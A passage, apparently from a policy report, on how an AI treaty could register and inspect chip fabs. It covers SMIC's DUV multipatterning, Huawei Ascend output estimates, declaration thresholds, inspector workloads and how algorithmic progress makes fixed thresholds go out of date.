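The weakness of this method is alignment. If the lines and gaps are each 25 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 22 and 28 nm. Wires that are too close together can short-circuit.

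Self-aligned double patterning needs only one exposure to place the lines. The fab prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a wall on each side of every ridge. Removing the ridges leaves walls 40 nm apart, two for each ridge. Quadruple patterning repeats the process with the walls as the new ridges, so a spacing of 128 nm becomes 64 nm and then 32 nm.

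The spacing now depends largely on the thickness of the film, which is easier to control than the position of a second exposure. But the method produces only long parallel lines. A circuit needs breaks in those lines, so the fab has to cut them with extra masks, and each cut has to land on the right line. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that placement errors get worse as multipatterning becomes more aggressive.

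Extra exposures take scanner time, and each round of spacer walls adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. The added steps also reduce yield. If a process has 100 extra steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the dies working, about 90% still work after all 100. If each step leaves 99.5% working, only about 61% do.

### One scanner for 28 nm and 7 nm

A fab can use the same scanner for 28 nm and 7 nm chips. At 28 nm, the finest wiring repeats roughly every 90 nm, so one exposure is enough. At 7 nm, the scanner prints ridges about as coarse, and deposition and etching machines then make the pattern finer.

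According to SemiAnalysis, ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nm-class logic, and probably finer nodes if someone subsidises the low output and yield. In September 2025, ASML could still sell these scanners to China, including to some SMIC sites. The Congressional Research Service calls equipment that serves both older and advanced processes "node-agnostic".

The number of scanners is more informative than the model, because it limits how many wafers a fab can make at each node:

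wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month ÷ exposures per wafer

A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 115,000 exposures a month. If a 28 nm wafer needs 10 exposures on this kind of scanner and a 7 nm wafer needs 40, one scanner supports about 11,500 wafers a month at 28 nm but only 2,900 at 7 nm. A 28 nm fab with four such scanners could therefore make at most about 11,500 wafers a month at 7 nm.

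It would also need more etching, deposition and measurement equipment, and buyers are not always honest about how they plan to use it. According to the think tank CSIS, as reported in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought tools of the kind SMIC needed after telling US suppliers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nm. CSIS's sources linked this equipment to SMIC's target of making 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025.

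### What teardowns show about SMIC's process

The best public evidence on how far SMIC has taken DUV comes from teardowns of the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that the wiring at a 32.5 nm pitch in SMIC's N+3 process was consistent with quadruple patterning, and the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, with double patterning. From the fifth wiring layer up, the pitch was 80 nm or more, which a single exposure can print.

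SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, performs like a flagship Android phone processor from three years earlier.

SMIC can probably make somewhat denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's 5 nm process. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, so it would cost more and leave less room for error. A press report reposted on SemiWiki as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* predicted a yield of around 30% at 5 nm and a price 50% above TSMC's. A government determined to have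 AI chips might accept that yield and price even if a company would not.

A teardown can also help estimate a fab's capacity. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks and how SMIC patterned each layer. An inspector could use such an analysis to estimate the exposures per wafer in the scanner formula. But a teardown of one working chip cannot show how many others failed.

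### Yield and die size

Outside estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips are low. Wccftech cites a CSIS estimate that 20% of its 7 nm chips are fully functional, and Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five dies made for the Chinese designer Cambricon miss their targets.

Die size explains much of this. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the yield is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip, which it assumes has a 70% yield. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die.

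The same defect density would give an 18% yield for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, close to the reported 20%. This match is weak evidence because the 70% figure is an assumption, but it suggests that SMIC could make phone chips profitably while struggling with large AI dies.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can overcome low yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes.

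Huawei has chosen smaller dies for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm² each. Dies of that size would yield 35% at the same defect density. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make them on N+3, and Huawei already had one version of the chip in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' March assessment therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for a buyer that can tolerate high costs.

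### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 805,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to make 600,000 of its 910C chips alone in 2026.

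| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | No figure |
| McGuire, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two dies, so Bloomberg's figure of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 would be enough for at most 800,000 of these chips. Writers also mix up years. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's September 2025 article gives a similar range for 2026, and only if Huawei had no foreign memory.

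A bigger problem is that estimates of Huawei's shipments include dies made by TSMC, and those dies aren't evidence of what a fab without EUV can do. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite US export controls, enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs. McGuire raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all the 910Bs and 910Cs. The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC, because the TSMC dies were due to run out by mid-2026.

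The third reason is that Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes 750,000 chips that use slower memory instead of HBM. SemiAnalysis left these chips out of its forecast because it considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The Hudson Institute cites a much lower estimate from the think tank IFP, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

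Even the lowest of these figures, 155,000 H100-equivalents, would matter a great deal under a treaty. At 40% of peak speed, that much hardware could complete about 19 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year, each a hundred times the size at which the MIRI draft bans training. Huawei's chips fall short of their rated speed in practice, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train a model on them. But even if poor software halved the chips' output, they could still complete nine or ten such runs a year.

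### From wafers to H100-equivalents without EUV

These totals reflect what Huawei could sell and package. To see what a DUV-only fab could make if a government gave it priority, take a fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month, or 300,000 a year, and run the usual conversion for the Ascend 950:

- About 137 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer.
- At a 35% yield, 48 of them work, enough for 24 chips with two dies each.
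- Each chip performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one wafer provides about 12 H100-equivalents.
- A year's wafers provide about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, before any limit from memory or packaging.

A leading-edge fab would make 12.6 million H100s from the same number of wafers at a 70% yield. The fab without EUV makes less than a third as much compute.

Chip design matters nearly as much as the manufacturing process. If the fab made the 910C instead, the chip's larger dies and 18% yield would give only about 5.4 H100-equivalents per wafer, or 1.6 million a year. Although the 950 is slower than the 910C, it gives Huawei more than twice as much computing power per wafer.

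SMIC's total capacity is uncertain. SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. In February, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the figure for all of China at less than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Even 20,000 wafers a month, used entirely for Ascend 950s, would make about 2.9 million H100-equivalents a year.

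### The same fab at 14 nm

If the other parties restricted 7 nm production, a state could fall back on 14 nm. Nvidia's V100, made on TSMC's closely related 12 nm process, is a reasonable guide to how well the state's chips would perform. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about an eighth as many as the H100, on a die of almost the same size.

At a 70% yield, a wafer of V100-class dies would provide about 5.3 H100-equivalents, and the same fab would make about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year. That is almost exactly what it would make with the 910C, because a good yield at 14 nm can make up for slower chips. A 70% yield on such large dies requires a very mature process, which SMIC may not have. With 400 mm² dies and the defect density assumed for 7 nm, the fab would still make about 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year.

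The buyer would pay a heavy penalty in the data centre:

| For 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100 | V100-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 79,000 |
| Wafers at 70% yield | 240 | 1,900 |
| Servers with eight chips each | 1,250 | 9,900 |
| Power used by the chips | 7 MW | 24 MW |

The extra 17 MW would cost about $12 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the roughly $300 million that 10,000 H100s cost in 2025, so electricity alone would not deter a state. Networking would be harder. Eight times as many chips need far more cables and switches, and they spend more time waiting for one another. Failures are also more frequent in a larger cluster. If each chip lasted five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four hours, and one of 79,000 would lose one every half hour. Engineers can save progress regularly and restart, but each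 interruption wastes some computing time.

These penalties would make 14 nm a terrible choice for a company competing with OpenAI, but they would not stop a state from breaking an agreement. At 40% of peak speed, about 63,000 V100-class chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. The fab, which a 7 nm threshold would leave off the register, would start the wafers for them in about two days. If networking losses halved the chips' speed, the run would need twice as many chips, or about four days of wafer starts.

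### Bonding DRAM onto 14 nm logic

In a speech in late 2025, Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed stacking 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM using hybrid bonding. According to TrendForce (2025), he argued that such a chip, made with an entirely Chinese supply chain, could approach the capabilities of Nvidia's 4 nm training processors.

As Epoch AI explains, data enters a conventional AI chip through its edges, so doubling a die's width quadruples its computing area but only doubles the room for memory connections. Bonding memory on top of the die eases this limit because the connections can cover the die's whole face. With contacts 10 µm apart, an 800 mm² die would have 8 million of them. If 1% carried data at one gigabit per second each, the chip could read 10 TB/s from memory, about three times as much as an H100.

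The claim about computing speed is much weaker. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives a speed of 120 trillion operations per second, about the same as the V100 and an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. Such a chip might rival Nvidia's at generating text, where memory is the bottleneck, but not at most training. According to Geopolitechs, Wei also described using the technology for a supercomputer with 10²¹ operations per second. That would take more than 8 million chips at 120 trillion operations per second each.

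Capacity is another limitation. DRAM sold as 18 nm holds about 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, so one layer over an 800 mm² die would hold 20 GB, a quarter of the H100's memory. More layers would add capacity but also trap heat, and DRAM loses its data faster when hot.

Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical and saw no evidence that it existed. Public results from 2026 add little evidence that it does. Huawei reports that stacking two layers of logic raised transistor density by 54% in its 2026 Kirin, but the Kirin is a small phone chip, and Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that 3D integration and computing in memory were prominent at a Beijing conference in September. Neither is a test of a large accelerator with DRAM bonded onto 14 nm logic.

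If the approach works, it would matter to a treaty mainly because it would remove the need for HBM. To bond one DRAM wafer to each logic wafer, the example fab would need 25,000 DRAM wafers a month, about a tenth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for CXMT in 2026. The bonding machines are mostly outside US export controls, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. A treaty that covered only HBM and side-by-side packaging would not cover plants that bond DRAM to logic, so drafters should add them.

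### Whether memory or logic runs out first

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM was the bottleneck. It expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, many of which would go unused for lack of HBM. With unlimited HBM, it thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

Epoch AI also considers HBM the main constraint in 2026, but Huawei can partly work around it. Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate are 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to LPDDR. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for prefill, the processing of prompts.

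By the summer, observers described a shortage of logic chips too. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity, although that figure covers the whole company, not just its 7 nm lines.

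A rough calculation shows how both accounts could be right. If SMIC made every die for the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate, at the yields above and with 20% lost in packaging, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, which would leave plenty of spare logic capacity. But it is more than half of the 20,000 that Reuters gave as an upper limit for China in February, and phone processors and other companies' AI chips need wafers too.

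Three pieces of evidence would largely settle the question:

- **Stocks of parts.** If memory is the bottleneck, working dies will pile up unpackaged. If logic is the bottleneck, memory will pile up instead.
- **A teardown of the Ascend 950.** It could confirm that SMIC made the dies and show which process it used.
- **SMIC's wafer starts and yield on 400 mm² dies.** The published capacity figures differ by a factor of three, and the yield figures for large dies are little better than rumours.

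The answer matters more for how much a DUV-only fab could contribute this year than for whether it should be on the register. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly through 2028, and a state could store dies until memory was available. A threshold that excluded these fabs because they currently lack memory would depend on a shortage that China is spending heavily to end.

### Declaring the machines or the process

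To cover the older-node route, a treaty could require declarations from every fab capable of multipatterning, or only from fabs that use multipatterning to make logic chips.

The capability rule would cover buyers like SiEn and Pensun, whatever they told their suppliers. But it would also cover many 28 nm and memory fabs, because nearly any fab with an immersion scanner can expose a layer twice, and memory makers routinely use the self-aligned methods for ordinary DRAM and flash. Most of these fabs could not make a 7 nm processor without new equipment and years of work on FinFETs.

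A rule based on whether a fab uses multipatterning would be much narrower and easier to check. A cross-section of a finished chip shows its pitch, the distance at which its lines repeat, and a fab without EUV needs multipatterning to make any pitch well below 71 nm. The finest wiring on 14 nm chips has a pitch of about 64 nm, so for logic this rule would cover nearly the same plants as the 16/14 nm threshold, plus a few that make 20 nm chips with flat transistors.

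Its weakness is that a fab could prepare for years before it had to declare, and the know-how is spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the rival foundry Hua Hong, at the government's direction. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report of three more fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, which together could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. A fab using a process developed elsewhere may need much less than the two years SMIC took to go from 14 nm to 7 nm.

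The process rule is still the better basis for a full declaration, but it needs an accompanying list of machines. Fabs that own immersion scanners and run only older processes could report their location and number of scanners, and give notice before adding equipment for finer patterning. The technical body could then use the scanner formula to estimate the maximum number of 7 nm wafers each fab could make. No published treaty proposal contains this arrangement. If Hua Hong's conversion took only a few months, notice of new equipment would come too late to be very useful, and the case for full declarations from every capable fab would be much stronger.

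## How much ordinary production each threshold would bring in

Full declarations from every capable fab would reveal a conversion like Hua Hong's early, but they would also cover much ordinary production. The table compares five possible triggers as of late 2026. Only the plant count in the first row is based on a published figure. The rest are estimates, and those for EUV and packaging are especially rough.

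| Trigger | Plants worldwide | Capacity (300 mm wafers a month) | Share going into AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic at 16/14 nm and below | About 50 | 1.5 million | About 7% |
| Logic at 7 nm and below | About 30 | 1 million | About 11% |
| Any use of EUV | 15–30 | 0.7–1.7 million, including DRAM | 20–30% |
| HBM production | 8–15 | 400,000–500,000 | Over 90% |
| Packaging that joins HBM to logic | 10–25 | 170,000–200,000 packaging wafers | Over 90% |

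Tightening the node threshold from 16/14 nm to 7 nm would exempt about 20 plants from declaration, but nearly nine-tenths of the production still covered would be ordinary chips. The memory and packaging triggers cover fewer plants, almost all of which produce mainly for AI.

### How the estimates work

In September 2025 the world had 48 commercial fabs that could make logic chips below 20 nm, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. Their average capacity is equivalent to 32,000 300 mm wafers a month. The 20 nm cut-off is close to the 16/14 nm threshold, but it misses FinFET plants with a larger node name, such as Intel's 22 nm lines. The count is about twice the fewer than two dozen plants reported for 2023, but that figure covered only chips below 14 nm, and databases may also list several fabs on one campus separately.

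SemiMedia (2025) reports a forecast by the industry association SEMI that capacity at 7 nm and below would pass a million wafers a month in 2026. That is about 31 fabs of average size.

Commercial databases disagree about which plants belong on such a list. Samsung offers chipmaking at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14 nm and other nodes, according to its website. The OECD found that SEMI's database lists Samsung's finest nodes as 3, 8, 9 and 11 nm, while TechInsights lists 3, 5, 10 and 14 nm. SEMI also records only one node per fab, often the finest, which overstates capacity at the leading edge. The OECD thinks the databases probably undercount Chinese capacity.

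AI might use about 1.35 million logic wafers in a year, which is 11% of a year's capacity at 7 nm and below, and 7% at 16/14 nm and below. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, a share that includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 of these wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, AI would use about 950,000 in a year. AI chips on 5 nm-class processes might add another 400,000, roughly what the four largest designers used across both nodes in 2025.

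The share was lower in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI used about 4% of capacity at 7 nm and below that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a projection of 688,000 AI wafers, which implies about 6%.

TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M* (2026) cites estimates of HBM capacity of 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month each for Samsung and SK Hynix, and about 100,000 for Micron by the end of the year. Together, these are roughly a tenth of the 4.1 million wafers a month that SEMI (2026) gives for all 300 mm memory. TrendForce reports planned capacities of 60,000 and 115,000 wafers a month for two of Samsung's DRAM fabs, so HBM would fill four to eight fabs of that size. The table allows for more fabs because memory makers produce HBM alongside ordinary DRAM, may stack it at other sites, and have Chinese competitors.

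A memory trigger loose enough to cover every memory fab would bring in mostly ordinary production, as the logic rules do. The OECD counts 79 fabs that can make ordinary DRAM or flash memory. TrendForce reports that AI will take nearly 20% of DRAM output in 2026, even after allowing for the extra capacity that HBM needs per gigabyte.

No one publishes a count of plants with EUV scanners. Epoch AI's estimates imply production of about 360,000 wafers a month at 3–5 nm, and 2 nm lines could add up to 200,000. That would be enough for 11 to 17 fabs of average size, to which the table adds an assumed five to ten DRAM fabs. SK Hynix and Micron are among the five largest EUV owners listed by TrendForce, so this trigger would cover memory fabs as well as logic fabs. Memory makers accounted for 51% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase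 in EUV machine shipments* (2026), although that figure includes DUV scanners.

The packaging estimate is the weakest because the OECD's database leaves out packaging plants. If a typical site can process 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, TrendForce's capacity figures imply 9 to 20 sites, and Intel and the Chinese packagers would add a few. The AI shares for packaging and HBM are more certain because they come from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025.

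### How many inspectors

The number of plants is only part of the workload:

inspector-days per year = plants × visits per year × inspectors per visit × days per visit

If five inspectors visit each plant four times a year for five days at a time, each plant takes 100 inspector-days a year. An inspector who also has to travel, write reports and train might spend 100 days a year on site, so each plant would need the equivalent of one full-time inspector. The widest trigger in the table would then require about 50 inspectors, and the HBM trigger about 10.

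These assumptions are similar to nuclear practice. Baker cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose annual stocktaking at a large nuclear site can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or a maximum of 140 inspector-days. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Quarterly visits to 50 fabs would total 200 a year, the same number the OPCW made to chemical plants in 2024.

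The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at the values above, starting from 50 plants.

| Assumption | Range | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 10 to 60 | 10 to 60 |
| Inspectors per visit | 2 to 10 | 20 to 100 |
| Days per visit | 2 to 14 | 20 to 140 |
| Visits per year | 1 to 12 | 13 to 150 |

The frequency of visits has the largest effect on the number of inspectors needed, especially if inspectors are on site permanently. Keeping two inspectors at a plant around the clock, in three shifts, would take 2,190 inspector-days a year, or about 22 full-time inspectors. Ten HBM plants under permanent watch would need about 220 inspectors, more than four times as many as quarterly visits to all 50 logic fabs. Negotiators who want to limit the size of the inspectorate should therefore negotiate the frequency of inspection before the nanometre threshold.

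The workload would also fall unevenly across countries. According to OECD figures, Taiwan has about 45% of logic capacity below 20 nm, the United States 24% and China 11%. If the threshold were wide and every plant were treated equally, inspectors would spend most of their time at fabs in Taiwan and the United States. That could help persuade China to accept such a threshold, but American chipmakers would probably oppose it.

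### Lost production and trade secrets

Inspectors' salaries could be a small part of the cost of inspections. Baker assumes that a nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, and warns that an AI agreement could cost much more than he estimates if inspections interrupted fabs. A leading-edge fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month would lose about 1,640 wafers in two days. At $20,000 each, the median price that Epoch AI uses for 3 nm, that is $33 million in lost revenue, nearly as much as the OPCW's verification budget for 2026.

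The fab could not easily make up lost production later. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. An inspectorate would do better to install instruments that count wafers on the machines and at the exits, and to send inspectors into the cleanroom only if the counts disagree.

The risk to trade secrets is harder to estimate. A modern chip takes more than 1,000 steps to make, and a competitor could learn a good deal from the order of those steps or the choice of machines. Inspectors might also see unreleased designs belonging to a foundry's customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete for some of the same customers, so each would worry that an inspector might later work for one of the others.

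The industry has not taken a public position on treaty inspections, but its comments on export controls suggest what it would ask for. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for 99% of US chip industry sales, wants controls that are "as minimally disruptive as possible" and written in consultation with companies. It also complains that governments trying to restrict AI focus too heavily on chips, because people can use AI computing power without owning the hardware. A phone-chip maker would have stronger grounds for that complaint, since it does not make AI hardware.

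Companies also guard basic capacity data. The OECD could publish its results only as national or regional totals because companies and data vendors would not otherwise have cooperated.

### Short declarations for most plants

Most plants could instead file a short declaration, with no routine inspections. It would state their location, node and capacity, and whether they make AI chips. Even the 16/14 nm trigger would require a declaration from only about 4% of the 1,326 fabs that the OECD counts as in production.

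Much of this information is already for sale. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a quarterly spreadsheet, covers the capacity and technology of more than 1,600 facilities, line by line. A company can hardly call its approximate capacity a secret when its competitors can buy an estimate. But the commercial figures rest partly on educated guesses, so an official declaration would reveal the true number unless other states saw only a range.

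Short declarations would also save most of the inspectors' time. AI needs about 110,000 logic wafers a month, enough to fill three or four average-sized fabs. If that work were spread over ten fabs, inspecting them quarterly would take ten inspectors. Each of the other 40 fabs could get one random two-day check a year by two inspectors, for a total of 160 inspector-days, or less than two full-time inspectors. Together that is about 12 inspectors, compared with 50 if every fab received full inspections.

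The random checks are necessary because a plant's owner could tick the wrong box. Ordinary capacity is also valuable to a state that wants more AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of TSMC's 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, if memory and packaging were available.

A treaty would also have to define what counts as making AI chips. TSMC is shifting some steps of its 3 nm process to other fabs to free up space. A fab that adds only a few layers to another plant's AI wafers could not make the chips alone, but it increases how many TSMC can produce. The simplest solution would be for such a fab to report the wafers it receives and returns, but not undergo the full inspections the main fab would face.

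### Combining logic and memory tests

Drafters could try to cover fewer ordinary plants by requiring two criteria at once, such as logic at 16/14 nm or below *and* HBM production. An AI accelerator usually needs both, so the combination seems a natural way to single out AI chip production.

This rule would cover almost nothing if it were applied to individual plants. The OECD found that 96% of the 48 fabs capable of advanced logic make only advanced logic, so only about two make anything else. Memory fabs are nearly as specialised. The rule could work only if it were applied to everything a company or country makes, and the result would then depend on how production was divided among companies or countries.

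Consider three imaginary countries:

- Country A has ten advanced logic fabs, three of which make AI dies, and no HBM plants.
- Country B has four HBM plants and no advanced logic.
- Country C has ten advanced logic fabs, three of which make AI dies, and two HBM plants.

Together they have 26 plants. Twelve make parts for AI accelerators, and the other 14 are ordinary logic fabs.

| Rule | Plants that declare | Ordinary plants among them | AI plants missed |
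|---|---|---|---|
| Either criterion | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| Both criteria in the same plant | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Both criteria in the same country | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Requiring both criteria to be met in the same country halves the number of ordinary plants on the register, but it misses seven of the 12 that matter. Countries A and B could cooperate without declaring anything. If each of A's three AI fabs devoted 1,000 wafers a month to H100-class dies, at a 70% yield, and B supplied six memory stacks for each working die, they would have the parts for 1.5 million accelerators a year. This would not require an elaborate scheme, because companies already make AI chips in a similar way, with logic from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea.

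An "and" rule, like the first US limits on AI chips, also lets a state escape it by failing whichever test it chooses, for instance by designing chips without HBM. Under an "or" rule, the state would have to fail both tests, which is much harder. However, an "or" rule would fill the register with irrelevant plants if either criterion were badly defined. A memory test that accidentally covered ordinary DRAM would do this even if the logic test were perfect.

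Requiring both logic and memory works reasonably well only at packaging plants, because the two are combined there. The packaging trigger in the first table already requires both, which helps explain its high AI share.

One of the two rules can also decide which plants declare, and the other which plants receive quarterly visits. In the example, all 26 plants could declare under the "or" rule, while only the 12 that make AI dies or HBM received quarterly visits. If the other 14 each had one short random check a year, the work would take about 13 inspectors. The same-country rule would take 12 inspectors if every plant on its register received quarterly visits, and it would leave out all of A's and B's plants.

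## How production thresholds go out of date

These counts of plants and inspectors describe late 2026, but a treaty would have to work for much longer. Two gradual changes make a fixed threshold less accurate each year, and they require opposite corrections.

Production thresholds go out of date partly because advanced manufacturing spreads into ordinary goods. When phones, and later cars and household appliances, move to a process node, a threshold at that node covers more plants that have nothing to do with AI. This is a reason to raise the threshold so that it covers fewer plants. For a process node, raising the threshold means setting it at a smaller number of nanometres.

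Progress in algorithms also makes thresholds go out of date. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, a state can break an agreement with fewer or slower chips. A fab that is too small or too old to matter in 2026 could matter in 2031, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### How fast the two drifts are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. It cites algorithms improving about 3-fold a year and the computing power a dollar buys growing about 1.3-fold a year.

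Many newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher, and they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities with the computation used to train them, and finds that the computation needed for a given ability falls about 6-fold a year (range 1 to 50), or 9-fold (range 3 to 40) for the models with the best algorithms.

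MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and finds progress of 60-fold a year by weighted average and 16-fold by median. Both figures describe how fast followers can reproduce what the leaders have already done, which is arguably the right measure for a state trying to catch up in secret. A commenter on the article called 60-fold an overestimate but also thought 3-fold too low.

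Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and better algorithms alone cut it about 3-fold a year.

All these numbers could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better training data. A secret project could still benefit if it could get the data.

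The gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement may have been only 20-fold, less than hardware improved in the same time. Such runs are tiny (an H100 could finish one in under a minute), so the larger figure is probably more accurate for the runs a treaty would restrict. But at large scale, most of the gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models, so progress could be slow for years and then jump.

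There is no standard rate at which advanced nodes spread into ordinary goods such as phones and PCs. These goods' share of production at 7 nm and below has recently fallen, as AI's share of that capacity rose from 4–6% in 2025 to about 11% in 2026. A treaty that capped AI chips would reverse this trend, because phone and PC makers would take over much of the freed capacity.

Limits on computing speed give a more useful rate. Between 2006 and 2023, the United States raised its export limit for computers 93-fold, an average of about 30% a year, partly to keep ordinary servers exempt.

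### A five-year example

A treaty signed in late 2026 could, hypothetically, exempt any fab whose chips, whatever their purpose, totaled less than 8,000 H100-equivalents a year. No published proposal contains this exemption. Chips totaling 8,000 H100-equivalents would provide about enough computing power to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and their logic dies would take about 190 leading-edge wafers.

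If ordinary chips get 1.3 times faster each year, a fab that makes the same number of them in 2031 will produce 3.7 times as much computing power. To keep exempting that fab, the limit would have to rise to:

8,000 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 30,000 H100-equivalents

To keep covering the same AI capability, the limit would have to fall. At 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, it would be:

8,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 33 H100-equivalents

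| Algorithmic progress per year | Limit that exempts the same ordinary fabs | Limit that covers the same AI capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30,000 | 250 | 120 |
| 3-fold | 30,000 | 33 | 900 |
| 6-fold | 30,000 | 1 | 29,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, no single number could come close to serving both purposes in 2031. At 3-fold a year, one wafer would supply enough logic for the whole run.

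Algorithmic progress also weakens a process-node threshold. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip, is about an eighth as fast as an H100. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, they would make up that difference in less than two years. At 6-fold a year, they would take about 14 months. A 7 nm threshold that was just strict enough in 2026 could be too loose by 2028.

A threshold may not need to fall as fast as the table implies. An ability that seems dangerous now may be commonplace in five years, as GPT-3's abilities are today, and inspectors would then have no reason to look for fabs that could reproduce it. Dangerous abilities are less likely to become commonplace under an agreement that halts progress for everyone. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, which would presumably slow the improvement in algorithms.

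### Computer export limits from 1984 to 2006

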